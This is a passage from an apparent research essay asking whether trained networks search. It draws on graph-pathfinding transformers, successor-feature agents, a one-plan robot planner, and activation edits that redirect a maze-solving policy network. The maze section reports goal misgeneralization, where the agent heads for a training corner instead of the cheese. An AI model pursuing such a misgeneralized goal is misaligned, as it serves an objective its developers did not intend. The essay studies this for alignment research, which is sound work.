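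The trained network gives the right answer for a held-out leaf by combining facts from many separate training examples. It has no stored answer for that leaf, so it is not quite a table. It isn't much of a search either, because it never follows a path to see where it leads, and the closeness it relies on was already in its weights before the question arrived. Choosing between first nodes is arguably choosing between plans, since each first node of the star belongs to exactly one path, but the network makes that choice without exploring the paths.

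The heuristic in A* is a better comparison. A* also has to search because its heuristic can be misleading, for instance when a wall blocks the straight line. The star-graph network has apparently stored an estimate good enough to follow without checking. This is still precomputation, but it covers more than the routes in the training data, so success on new targets is weak evidence of search.

### When the graph is new each time

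The networks described so far can answer questions only about the graph they trained on, because their input can specify a source or a target but not a new edge. The star graph first became known as a test in a different form, which Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan published in 2024. In their version, each prompt lists the edges of a new graph with randomly assigned node names, followed by the question. Stored routes are useless in this version, and the transformers failed even on tiny graphs.

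Part of the trouble is that language models learn to predict each node of the answer when given the correct nodes before it. After the first step of a star graph, the network can predict every node by finding the one edge that leads on from the previous node. This removes almost all of the loss without the network learning to pick the right path. Bachmann and Nagarajan called this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

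Predicting more than one node at once helps here as well. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained networks on star graphs with two paths of five nodes each, counting the start. Networks trained to predict only the next node stayed at 50% accuracy, the same as guessing, however many examples they had. Networks that also predicted the node after that reached 100% with half a million examples.

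To see how, Huang and colleagues analysed a simplified two-layer transformer on paths of three nodes. Its first layer attends to the target, and its second layer finds the edge leading into the target and returns the node at the other end. Working backwards like this is sensible because the target has only one edge leading in, while the start has several leading out. Their proof covers a single backward step, but they found similar attention patterns in an ordinary eight-layer transformer on graphs with five paths of five nodes.

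Predicting several nodes also helps where the shortcut is unavailable. Huang and colleagues also used binary trees, where every node on the way to the target branches, so the previous node never determines the next one. Training on the next node alone began to work on these trees, but predicting several nodes was still better in most settings. The difference was largest on 3-SAT, a standard logic problem that asks for true-or-false values satisfying every condition in a list. Accuracy there rose from 10% to 87% when the network learned to predict seven tokens at once.

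Whether tracing a path backwards counts as search depends on the graph. In a star or a tree, each node has only one predecessor, so the network never has to choose between alternatives. The method resembles Gauss–Jordan elimination, Vendrov's example of a procedure that computes an answer directly. But unlike the stored tables, it works on a map the network has never seen.

*The Depth Ceiling* by Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) examines how far back networks can trace. It also used star graphs in the prompt, but rewarded only the correct first node and trained each network on paths of a single length. With no shorter paths to train on, a network had to learn the whole method at once. A small transformer with 1.6 million weights solved three-step paths but failed on four-step paths. This fits the failure Huang and colleagues saw with ordinary training, since their five-node paths have four steps.

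Much larger models did only slightly better. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps after further training on the task. GPT-5.4 reached seven with a few examples in the prompt and its written reasoning switched off. The standard was low, because any accuracy reliably above guessing counted as success. Models trained on five-step paths could handle up to eight steps in tests, yet models trained on six-, seven- or eight-step paths never did better than guessing. So the models could use the method on longer paths than they could learn it from.

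Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small transformers traced at least 15 steps after training on a mixture of short and long paths. In their own tests, models that could write out the backward steps solved 20-step graphs after only 20 training updates. Hubinger and colleagues' toy model suggests that a network facing a new map each time would benefit most from searching. These experiments show that a large potential benefit from search does not guarantee that training will find it.

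Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, study a task in which the network does have to choose between alternatives. Each prompt describes a new directed graph, which may contain branches, loops and dead ends, and the network performs a depth-first search. It moves to an unvisited neighbour, continues from there, and returns to the previous node when no unvisited neighbours remain. It outputs every move, including the returns, so the text records what it has already tried. This is search in the structural sense, carried out over many predictions.

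They prove that two layers are enough to do this efficiently. On a graph with *N* nodes, the amount of information a one-layer transformer must pass on grows with *N*², while each layer of a two-layer transformer needs to pass on only about *N* log *N*. Further layers let the network check whether a branch leads to the target before entering it. With *k* layers, where *k* is at least 3, it can look 1 + 2^(*k*−3) steps ahead, or 2 steps with three layers, 5 with five and 17 with seven.

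Ma and Sojoudi also prove that training can produce the two-layer version and that it then works on unseen graphs. The training data are carefully chosen examples of depth-first search, so the network learns the procedure from a demonstration, whereas Xu and colleagues' networks had to discover it.

Changing the target token can redirect this network, just as it can the networks in *ALPINE*. But plain depth-first search uses the target only to decide when to stop. Given a new target, the network can visit the same nodes in the same order as before until it reaches that target, whereas the two stored tables can send a path in a different direction from the first step.

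## Agents that take a new reward or goal without comparing plans

The path tables and the transformers trained on graphs accept only a place to reach as their target. In reinforcement learning, the target is usually a reward, which can give every state its own value, so it can express "fetch the parcel but keep off the carpet" as well as "go to the kitchen". Most agents learn a policy for one reward and need more training when it changes. Agents that use successor features need much less retraining because they store predictions of what will follow each action and combine them with the current reward.

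### Successor features

The neuroscientist Peter Dayan introduced the successor representation in 1993. For each state, it records how much time the agent can expect to spend in every other state under its current policy, with later visits counting for less. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* explains that multiplying each expected time by the reward in that state and adding the results gives the value of the starting state.

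Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, extended this from states to features. A feature is any measurable aspect of a step, such as whether the agent picked up food. The reward for a step is φ · w, where φ lists the step's features and w lists what each feature is worth. (The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products.) The successor features of taking action *a* in state *s* are the expected future totals of each feature,

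ψ(*s*, *a*) = expected value of φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …,

where φ₁ belongs to the step the agent takes now, φ₂ to the next one, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less. Since every step's reward is φ · w, the total reward to expect from the action is

Q(*s*, *a*) = ψ(*s*, *a*) · w.

The agent takes the action with the highest Q. When the reward changes, it needs only the new w and one such multiplication per action.

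A simulated mouse faces two doors. The left door leads to a room with food and the right door to a room with water, and the trial ends when the mouse enters either room. The first feature is food and the second is water, so ψ(left) = (1, 0) and ψ(right) = (0, 1). If food is worth 5 and water 1, the left door scores 5 and the right door 1, so the mouse goes left. If the weights change from (5, 1) to (1, 5), the scores swap and the mouse goes right on the next trial.

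If the weights stay at (5, 1) but the rooms behind the doors are swapped, the stored predictions still place the food on the left, so the mouse goes left and finds water. If each visit moves the prediction for a door halfway towards what the mouse found there, the left door's score falls from 5 to 3, 2 and 1.5 over three visits. It approaches 1, the right door's outdated score, but never reaches it, so a mouse that always takes the higher-scoring door will never find the food. The mouse has to try the right door for some other reason, such as a rule that makes it explore at random now and then. After those three visits to the left, a single visit to the right would raise that door's score to 3, above the left door's 1.5, and correct the choice.

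### Predictions that assume a policy

Successor features also depend on what the agent will do after its first step. Suppose the food room contains bread and cheese, the mouse can take only one, and its policy has always been to take the bread. With bread, cheese and water as the features, ψ(left) = (1, 0, 0) and ψ(right) = (0, 0, 1). If the weights become (0, 5, 1), the left door scores 0 and the right door 1, so the mouse goes for the water and misses the cheese, because ψ(left) is based on its policy of taking the bread. If someone put the mouse inside the food room, it would choose correctly, because taking the cheese has its own stored prediction there.

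Barreto and colleagues address this with generalized policy improvement. The agent stores successor features for several policies, scores each action under every policy using the new weights, and takes the action with the highest score under any of them. If a second stored policy takes the cheese, its prediction for the left door is (0, 1, 0), which scores 5, and the mouse goes left. With exact predictions, this method never does worse than the best stored policy. It can do better than all of them, because it may choose one policy's action in one state and another's in the next. If the predicted values are off by up to ε, the guarantee weakens by 2ε/(1 − γ).

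Barreto and colleagues also limit how far the agent can fall short of the best possible policy for a new reward. If all the stored policies are optimal for their own rewards and the predictions are exact, the loss is at most

2 × φ_max × *D* / (1 − γ),

where φ_max is the greatest length of any feature list and *D* is the distance from the new weights to the nearest weights for which the agent has a policy. Let φ_max be 1, γ be 0.9 and the new weights have length 1, so that total rewards lie between −10 and 10. At a distance of 0.1, the agent loses at most 2. At a distance of 1, the limit is 20, which is the whole range and so guarantees nothing.

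In one experiment, an agent moved through four rooms, collecting good objects and avoiding bad ones. The values of three types of object changed every 20,000 steps, which started a new task. Over 250 tasks, agents with successor features earned more than twice the average reward of a rival method that also reused old policies. They kept learning within each task, though, so the figure reflects both immediate adaptation and ordinary training. In another experiment, a simulated robot arm trained on four target positions also improved at reaching eight others. The researchers had helped by supplying the distance to each of the 12 targets as a feature.

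Generalized policy improvement comes closer to search than anything in a path table. It scores alternatives at run time by an explicitly represented criterion that anyone can replace. With ten stored policies and four possible actions, it compares 40 numbers. Under Vendrov's definition, which comes in degrees, this would count as a little search, and it arguably fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition too. But the list of policies is fixed before the new reward arrives, and the agent can't extend it by computing for longer. A planner that knew where the cheese was could work out how to get it even if none of its earlier policies had got it.

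### Telling people about a change

The two swaps distinguish successor features from two other ways of choosing. An agent that stores only a final score for each door can't respond to either swap until it goes through the doors again. A planner that stores a map of what leads where can respond to both if someone updates the map. The cheese example is a third test, where a new reward changes what the agent should do later.

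| What the agent uses | Rewards swapped | Connections swapped | New reward changes a later choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored scores | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Successor features of one policy | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Planning with an updated map | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Neuroscientists used this contrast to study how people choose. Participants learned two sequences of three images, each ending in a reward. They then saw the sequences again from the middle image onwards, with one change. In the reward revaluation games, the experimenters swapped the rewards at the ends. In the transition revaluation games, they swapped the final images, so that each middle image led to the other ending. Either change should reverse participants' preference between the two starting images, even though they had not seen those images since the change. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent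 Control* notes that researchers had traditionally taken a reversal in either type of game as a sign of planning from a model.

The analysis covered 58 people who each played 20 games. Their preferences shifted much more after reward revaluation (*t* = 10.14) and transition revaluation (*t* = 9.05) than in control games where nothing changed. The shift was larger after reward revaluation than after transition revaluation (*t* = 2.89, *p* < 0.01). People who only planned would shift equally in both conditions, and people who used only successor features would not shift at all after transition revaluation. A mixture of the two fitted the results best.

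In a second experiment, 88 people made their own choices in a game set in a castle. Their odds of switching to the better first move were about 2.2 times as high after reward revaluation as after transition revaluation. People might simply find new rewards easier to learn than new connections, so the experimenters added a condition like the cheese example, in which a large new reward appeared in a room that participants had learned to pass up. This changed the best choice halfway through the game. Although only a reward had changed, people adjusted about as poorly as they did to new connections. This is strong evidence that they rely partly on stored predictions. How they learn those predictions is less clear. Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025), in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, point out that researchers have mostly assumed one learning rule without testing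 it against others.

The experiment could separate planning from stored predictions only because the participants saw the new connections. After a hidden change, a planner with an outdated map fails too, like A* at the blocked passage in the ring of eight cells. A fair test for search therefore has to show the agent the change and then ask for a choice at a point it hasn't revisited since. It should also check that the agent has registered the change, as this experiment did by repeatedly asking participants which of the middle images they preferred.

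Passing the test doesn't prove that an agent searches when it chooses, either. It could have rehearsed the new connections and corrected its stored predictions before it was asked. People took longer to answer after transition revaluation, which is indirect evidence that they planned more when their stored predictions were out of date.

### One representation for many rewards

Successor features still require a stored list of policies and a set of features, which someone must choose or a separate procedure must learn. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, replaced both with a pair of networks, the forward-backward representation. The agent has a policy for every possible list *z* of *d* numbers. The backward network gives each state *s'* a list B(*s'*), which roughly describes the ways of reaching it. The forward network gives a list F(*s*,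 *a*, *z*), which describes where the agent is heading if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows policy *z*. Training uses no reward. It adjusts the networks until F · B matches the time the agent will spend in *s'*, counting later visits for less, divided by how often *s'* appears in the training data.

Policy *z* always takes the action with the highest F(*s*, *a*, *z*) · *z*. To pursue a new reward *r*, the agent sets *z* to the average of *r*(*s'*) × B(*s'*) over states from its training data. F · *z* is then the sum, over all states, of expected visits times reward, which is the value of the action under policy *z*. The policy therefore takes the action with the highest value under its own value function in every state, which makes it optimal by a standard result in reinforcement learning. Touati and Ollivier prove that this holds for any bounded reward if training is perfect,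 and they stress that the agent does no planning once it has the reward.

When the target is a single goal state *g*, *z* is just B(*g*). Subtracting a multiple of the B lists of certain states makes the agent avoid them on the way, and adding B(*g*₁) and B(*g*₂) makes it go to whichever of the two goals is nearer. The best values for reaching the nearer goal are not the sum of the values for the two separate goals, so the agent can't be adding up two stored skills. The forward network takes the combined *z* as an input and predicts the results of a different policy.

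Touati and Ollivier tested the method on mazes, a simulated robot arm and the video game Ms. Pacman. In Ms. Pacman, the goals were 148 positions that the agent could reach only by avoiding monsters. With enough numbers in *z*, the method matched agents trained specifically to reach goals, and about 100 were enough even for Ms. Pacman. With only 25, an agent in a small maze often stopped next to its goal. A short list of numbers can't represent every reward, and the agent treats any part of a reward that is uncorrelated with B as zero.

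*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) shows that an exact representation needs at least as many numbers as there are combinations of state and action. A world with three states and three actions therefore needs nine, and a world with continuous states needs infinitely many. With fewer, the predicted values for some rewards are arbitrarily far off. Training is also difficult because the predictions and the policy depend on each other. In the three-state world, the networks had not settled on a correct representation after 100,000 training steps.

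Zheng and colleagues' version avoids this circularity by predicting the results of one fixed policy, the one that produced the training data. It then chooses the best action on the assumption that this policy takes over afterwards. This is in effect the mouse with a single stored policy, and it can miss the cheese for the same reason. It still scored higher than the original method on eight of ten groups of tasks, though some of the differences were small. On these tasks, the original method apparently lost more from unstable training than it gained from taking its own later choices into account.

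The version of the original method that controls humanoid bodies makes almost no comparisons between actions. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta Motivo, a model trained to move a simulated human figure with 23 powered body parts. The figure can make infinitely many slightly different movements at each moment, so the model can't score them all. Instead, another network learns during training to output a high-scoring action directly. At run time, this network takes the body's state and *z* and returns a movement without scoring any alternatives.

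Users can give Meta Motivo a reward, a pose to reach or a recorded motion to copy. For a pose, *z* is the pose's B list, and for a motion, it is the average of the B lists along the recording. Tirinzoni and colleagues report that the model is competitive with methods trained for specific tasks and better than the planning-based systems they compared it with. Some of this performance comes from training with a collection of human motion recordings. Plain forward-backward training tends to collapse to a few poor policies when the data cover too little of what the body can do, so the researchers added a training term that keeps the model's movements close to the recorded ones.

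*BFM-Zero* (2025) brought the approach to a real robot, the Unitree G1, which switches between motions, poses and rewards without retraining. By the three-part definition of retargetability, these models do well on the size of the intervention, since a short list of numbers is enough to give them a new target. Their range of targets covers a wide variety of rewards, but *OMG* (2026), which describes another humanoid system, notes that their skills stay close to low-level movement. These skills are much more limited than Wentworth's example of planning a drive to Seattle. Within that range, though, the models show that a system can act well on a reward it never trained on, without comparing plans.

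### A planner that imagines only one plan

These agents choose one action, see what happens and choose again, without writing out a plan. *Beyond Action Prediction* (Du, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, HIJP, that produces a plan several steps long but considers no alternatives to it. HIJP receives a camera image of the present situation and an image of the goal, and an encoder turns each into a list of numbers. An inverse model takes both lists and returns an action, and a predictor estimates the list that will follow from that action.

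To plan, the system alternates between the inverse model, which chooses an action, and the predictor, which estimates the resulting state. The inverse model then chooses the next action from that state. After five rounds, the system carries out the five actions, takes a new image and starts again. Competing methods mostly use the same kind of predictor to search. In the cross-entropy method, for example, a program samples many action sequences, predicts where each one leads, keeps the best and samples new sequences similar to them.

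The training data are recordings of past behaviour, with no rewards. Du and colleagues pick a moment in a recording, treat a randomly chosen later image as the goal, and train the inverse model to return the action that followed that moment. They also feed the inverse model's actions into the predictor and train both so that the predicted state matches the one in the recording. This prepares the predictor for planning, when it has to work with the inverse model's actions instead of recorded ones.

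HIJP was tested on moving between two rooms, reaching with an arm, pushing a block and handling a cube, with goals 10 to 75 steps away. It succeeded in 86.8% of trials. The next best system, which also plans without search, succeeded in 81.9%, and the best system that searches succeeded in 78.0%. HIJP planned 1.9 to 16.5 times as fast as LeWM, which searches with the cross-entropy method.

These systems differ in both their networks and their planning. To isolate the effect of planning, Du and colleagues kept HIJP's trained networks and replaced only the alternating procedure with a cross-entropy search. The table gives the percentage of successful trials, averaged over the four goal distances.

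| Task | One imagined plan | Search with the same networks |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with an arm | 81.5 | 75.5 |
| Pushing a block | 69.5 | 55.0 |
| Handling a cube | 96.5 | 77.5 |

The comparison is probably biased towards the single plan, since the training prepared the networks for exactly that procedure. It still shows that a system can be good at reaching new goals without search, even when it has a predictor that a search could use, but it doesn't show that search generally makes planning worse. On the hardest task, pushing the block, HIJP's success rate fell from 90% with goals 10 steps away to 42% with goals 75 steps away, while the search's rate fell from 78% to 24%.

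HIJP does not search in the structural sense, because each round of planning produces one sequence of actions and no part of the system scores that sequence or any other. On Vendrov's scale, it ranks below generalized policy improvement, which compares a few stored options. Hubinger and colleagues' definition also excludes HIJP, because the system represents its goal explicitly but has no objective function that ranks possible plans by how close they come to that goal.

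HIJP has a better claim to being search under Wentworth's functional definition. It takes a goal and returns a plan, and the plan usually works. But its range of goals may not be broad enough, because each trained system handles a single environment and the longest tests covered only 75 steps. HIJP also lacks the check on consequences that Wentworth describes. It predicts consequences but uses them only to choose the next action, so it would not detect that a plan was heading the wrong way until it took a new image. One commenter suggested to Wentworth the word "planning" in place of "search", and that seems to describe HIJP better.

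Suppose HIJP had learned the mouse's two rooms, and someone then swapped the rooms and corrected only the predictor. Given a picture of the food as its goal, the system would still choose the left door, because the inverse model picks the first action before the predictor runs. The predictor would then correctly predict the room with water, and the inverse model would continue from there without revisiting the choice of door. A search using the same corrected predictor could simulate both doors and choose the one that now leads to the food. HIJP could choose that door only after its inverse model had also learned the new layout.

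## A maze-solving network redirected by changing one activation

The path tables, graph-trained transformers and humanoid models all have an input for the target. Many trained networks have none, so redirecting them requires changing something inside. The Craftax experimenters tried this on their agent's activations and failed. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, had more success with a network that receives only a picture of a maze. They could often choose where it went by changing one number partway through its computation.

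### Cheese or corner

The network controls a mouse in a maze that contains a piece of cheese. Another group, led by Lauro Langosco, trained it by reinforcement learning. It has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers. Each convolutional layer produces a grid of numbers, computing each number from a small patch of the previous grid, so information moves only a short distance per layer. Fully connected layers at the end combine information from the whole picture. The network has no memory and chooses each move from the current picture alone.

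The network trained on 100,000 mazes in which the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right, and it received a reward when the mouse reached the cheese. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for an unintended goal.

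The mouse's choice between the cheese and the corner is partly predictable. Mini and colleagues collected 5,239 runs in mazes with a decision square, where the routes to the two separate. A statistical model based on three distances correctly predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese in 82.4% of runs, against 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The mouse was more likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was close to the corner, few steps from the decision square, or close to that square in a straight line.

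The straight-line effect is surprising, because only the number of steps would matter to an agent that simply planned for reward. However, straight-line distance and number of steps from the decision square are strongly correlated, and leaving out straight-line distance lowered the model's accuracy only to 81.7%. Across 13 networks trained with cheese regions of different sizes, the effect was absent in three and reversed in a fourth. The effect also concerns which goal the mouse pursues, which may have little to do with how it finds its way.

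Mixed goals also appear in other maze networks. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to seek coloured shapes in small mazes, most of them first on one shape and then on another. The agents still valued features of the first goal after training on the second. The experiments measured the agents' choices but did not examine how they find routes.

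### Finding and editing the cheese channels

After eight of the 15 convolutional layers, the mouse network's activations form 128 channels. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid laid over the picture, which makes 32,768 activations in all. Mini and colleagues looked through the channels and found 11 whose positive values followed the cheese's position in the maze.

To check what these channels carry, they ran the network on a second maze, copied the 11 channels' activations into its computation for the first maze, and ran the remaining layers. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, copying them from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing. Across 200 mazes, the most likely action at the decision square changed in 11% of cases when the locations matched and in 40% when they differed. So the channels carry mostly the cheese's location and a little other information.

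A second experiment measured the average change in action probabilities over all the open squares of 30 mazes. For the cheese channels, the change was 0.88% when the cheese locations matched and 1.26% when the second maze was random. For 11 other channels picked at random, it was 0.60% and 0.54%, so the cheese's location made little difference.

The researchers then set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5 at every step and let the rest of the network run as usual. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that matched the edited activation. The match is only approximate, because the channel's 16 × 16 grid of activations covers a maze of up to 25 × 25 squares.

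### How well the mouse follows the edit

Mini and colleagues measured success by the normalized path probability. These mazes have no loops, so exactly one direct route leads from the start to each square. If the route has *t* steps and the network gives the correct move at each step the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₜ, the score is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₜ)^(1/*t*).

This is the geometric mean of the probabilities, so a long route doesn't score lower just for being long. One low-probability junction still lowers the score considerably. A four-step route with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.52, while their ordinary average is 0.7.

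The researchers removed the cheese, aimed the edit at each square in turn and coloured the square by its score to make what they call a retargetability heatmap. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited only channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network probably has other ways of tracking the cheese outside those 11 channels.

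These scores are not success rates. A mouse that made the correct move with probability 0.695 at each of 20 steps would complete the route without a wrong move about once in 1,400 attempts, though it might still arrive after pausing or turning back. The averages also include squares near the path from the start to the top-right corner, which score fairly well even without an edit because the mouse tends to go that way. The edit raised the average score at every distance from this path, but scores fell as the distance grew and were lower in larger mazes.

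The mouse was especially hard to steer to the bottom right. When the researchers copied in activations from mazes with the cheese there, the mouse usually went to the top right instead. Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) describe the same project in a blog post also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*. In the comments, one of the researchers guessed that redirecting the mouse in the largest mazes would work about 50% of the time for the top left and 14% for the bottom right.

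Under the three-part definition of retargetability, the intervention is tiny, the only possible targets are places in the maze, and how well the network reaches them varies greatly from place to place.

### A location that can be moved

The experiments give good evidence that the network represents a location, that later layers use it to steer the mouse, and that editing the network can change that location. A different edit supports this. The researchers recorded the activations in a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference as the mouse moved around. The mouse then mostly ignored the cheese. The same difference also worked in another maze if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, so it seems to depend on the cheese's location and very little on the walls.

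One commenter asked Turner and colleagues why they described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation, since it might just encode a belief about where the cheese is. One of them replied that by "cheese-seeking motivation" they meant whatever part of the computation draws the mouse towards a place, so changing the believed location also changes the motivation. The commenter doubted that editing beliefs would give reliable control over a smarter agent with complicated plans. The researcher agreed, and did not think it very practical to retarget the search of an artificial general intelligence.

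How much the edit shows depends on this dispute. If a target is broadly defined as whatever state the behaviour brings about, the edit gives the mouse a new target. But if channel 55 holds a belief, the edit works much like painting a piece of cheese on the picture, and the mouse is still looking for cheese. Another commenter similarly noted that applying the subtraction to the picture itself would trivially remove the cheese, and suggested trying it at later and later layers. The commenter expected it to stop working where the mouse starts planning its moves. That would locate the point where the network has finished using the cheese's location, but it wouldn't show whether a planner or a simple rule had used it.

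### Two circuits that would both respond

Turner and colleagues wrote that they did not yet deeply understand how the rest of the network uses the cheese channels. At least two kinds of circuit would produce the same response to the edit.

The first would spread distances outwards from the marked square, which gets 0. The open squares next to it get 1, their other open neighbours get 2, and so on, with walls blocking the spread. The mouse then steps to the neighbouring square with the lowest number. This is search in the structural sense, because the circuit explores the maze at run time and compares the ways out of each junction by remaining distance. Convolutional layers can do this, as *Pathfinding Neural Cellular Automata* (2023) demonstrates with weights set by hand.

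The second would apply learned local rules about direction and walls. It might prefer the open passage that points most directly towards the mark. It might also treat an open square with walls on three sides as a wall, unless the square holds the mouse or the mark. Repeating this rule fills in dead ends from their tips inwards. In a maze without loops, only the route between the mouse and the mark remains, and the mouse can follow it without measuring any distances. Dead-end filling is a borderline case of search because it narrows down the possible routes at run time but never ranks one against another.

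Moving the mark redirects both circuits. In the first, the numbers spread from a new square. In the second, the preferred direction changes and a different corridor stays unfilled.

Hoover, Blayney and Whittington (2026), in *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models*, trained small systems of both kinds. One, with 18 learned parameters, fills dead ends. It solved every 30 × 30 test maze with a single route, but none in a harder set with loops. They then added a layer that repeatedly updates each open cell by summing its neighbours' values, adding 1 if the cell is the goal, and dividing the total by a learned number greater than 4. The values settle so that they fall with distance from the goal. With this layer and 29 parameters in all, the system solved 999 of the 1,000 harder mazes. Perfect performance on loop-free mazes therefore doesn't show that a system calculates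 distances.

Other networks seem to learn dead-end filling without being designed to do it. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) compared one trained network with the dead-end-filling algorithm on 143,000 mazes. Their outputs agreed 98.8% of the time, including on mazes with loops, where both gave the same wrong answers. They agreed less when the starting square had several exits, where dead-end filling still works but the network's accuracy on small mazes fell from 100% to 72%. *NeuralSolver* (2024) describes another maze network that appears to work inwards from dead ends.

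Both of these networks can repeat the same layers as often as a maze requires. In Hoover and colleagues' system, the spread took about as many updates as the longest distance in the maze, up to 152. The mouse network has only seven convolutional layers left after the edit, and even in a 13 × 13 maze, the route between opposite corners takes at least 24 steps. A circuit that spread distances one cell per layer from the edited activation would therefore run out of layers on long routes, even though the last few layers use a coarser grid. It could handle those routes only if earlier layers had already computed which parts of the maze connect.

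There are slight signs of such preparation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) suggest that the same network's second convolutional layer might be starting a flood from the mouse's position, with "mouse goes right" spreading along one path and "mouse goes up" along another. They describe these patterns as fuzzy, and also suggest that the network may have discarded short dead ends by the layer that Mini and colleagues edited.

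If so, this might help explain where the edit fails. The network could already have removed a side corridor far from the route to the top right by the time the edit marks a square inside it. Real cheese is in the image from the first layer, so it could keep the network from removing its corridor. This is speculative, and the pull of the top-right corner may be enough to explain the failures.

The network outputs a direction for the mouse to move. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023) compares two mazes that differ by one wall, which determines whether the route to the cheese starts upwards or to the right. Channel 121 in the last convolutional layer was strongly active when the route went up and almost inactive when it went right. Switching this channel off in 1,000 mazes with the cheese at the bottom right, where going up seldom helps, raised the share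 in which the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%. The network therefore takes at least some decisive walls into account, as either circuit would.

### A maze with two routes

A maze with a loop would help distinguish the circuits. Suppose the marked square is four squares above the mouse, and two corridors lead there. One goes two squares up, four right, two up and four left, for 12 steps. The other goes two left, four up and two right, for 8. A circuit that spreads distances gives the first square of the left corridor 7. It gives the first square of the upward corridor 9, because the shortest way from that square to the mark goes back past the mouse and through the left corridor. The mouse therefore goes left. A rule based on the direction of the mark sends it up. Dead-end filling leaves both corridors open, so it doesn't determine which one the mouse takes.

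The experimenter would first need to block each corridor in turn to check that the mouse can reach the mark through the other. Testing the mouse in mirror images of the maze would help separate a preference for the shorter route from a tendency to head for the top-right corner.

If the mouse reliably took the shorter route, even when that route first led away from the marked square, its behavior would be hard to explain by local rules. If it didn't, the result would be less conclusive, because the network was never trained on mazes with loops. It might have learned to spread a signal from the marked square without counting steps, which is enough in a loop-free maze because the signal can reach the mouse only through the correct passage.

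A researcher could also look in the layers after the edited one for activations that rise with the number of steps to the marked square, among squares at the same straight-line distance from it. The network might compute these values without using them, so the researcher would also have to overwrite them. If the circuit compares distances, raising the values along the left corridor should make the mouse go up, even though the mark and the walls stay where they are. Researchers have found evidence of planning inside a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, so a trained network can contain more than local rules. But redirecting the mouse with a single activation doesn't show that this network does.

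## Whether compactness separates search from memory

The path tables, the graph-trained transformers and the maze network all switch targets, but only among places on a map. Someone who treats retargetability as a sign of search can accept all three cases and still doubt that they generalise. Storing a separate answer for every goal takes more room as the number of goals grows, and training tends to favour compact solutions. On this argument, a trained network that handles a great many goals can't be storing the answers, so it must be working them out by search. If the argument holds, retargetability over a wide enough range of goals is good evidence of search.

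### Why a compact network might have to search

Wentworth bases the argument on how many of a network's weights a solution constrains. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, and one solution needs particular values for 200 of them while another needs particular values for 600. The first leaves 800 weights free to vary and the second only 400, so the first takes up a larger share of the possible settings and training is more likely to find it. Training therefore selects for compactness as well as reward. If the training problems are also varied, compactness favours a few general parts over many specialised ones.

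Search is an obvious candidate for such a part. Hubinger and colleagues argued that a network doesn't need to store a complicated policy if it stores a way of finding one. Wentworth adds that reusing one search for subproblems saves more space.

Thane Ruthenis, a commenter on Wentworth's post, pointed out a more direct pressure against memorisation. Agents often face new problems, and they can't memorise the answers to those in advance. Wentworth agreed that he had left this out of the post. The argument is good against plain tables, but the networks with geometric memory reached targets that no training route had reached, without exploring any paths.

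### Small weights and short descriptions

Vendrov doubts that training favours compactness in the relevant sense. The usual measure of a program's complexity is its description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that does the same thing. This measure ignores running time, which Vendrov argues is largely why search looks simple. His extreme example is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it until it happens to be in order. It may be the shortest sorting program there is, but it needs an average of 3.6 million shuffles to sort ten different items. Bogosort is also very easy to retarget, since changing its test from ascending to descending order is enough.

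A neural network has a fixed amount of computation for each answer. Vendrov imagines one limited to 50 sequential steps, with 100 million multiplications and additions per step and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Training adjusts the weights to give the best approximate answer within such limits. If the network uses some of these resources to compare candidates, it has less left for a better rule that produces an answer directly. Vendrov thinks the trained network might well be "a diffuse bundle of heuristics".

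He also argues that training measures simplicity differently. Weight decay, a common training technique, pulls weights towards zero, which favours networks whose squared weights have a small sum. Suppose two settings of 100 weights do equally well at a task. In the first, every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, with the signs chosen at random. In the second, one weight is 2 and the rest are zero. The squares add up to 1 in the first setting and 4 in the second, so weight decay favours the first. But describing the first takes at least 100 bits, one for each sign, whereas describing the second takes only the position and value of its one nonzero weight.

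The two kinds of simplicity may still go together in practice. Vendrov himself mentions an experiment in which weight decay gradually replaced memorised answers with a general algorithm. In the comments on Wentworth's post, Lucius Bushnaq described calculations in which solutions with fewer and smaller independent features occupy broader regions of the space of weights. Bushnaq thought this sounded like a measure of complexity but was not sure it matched description length. Vendrov replied that his view would depend on whether the two measures were roughly equivalent.

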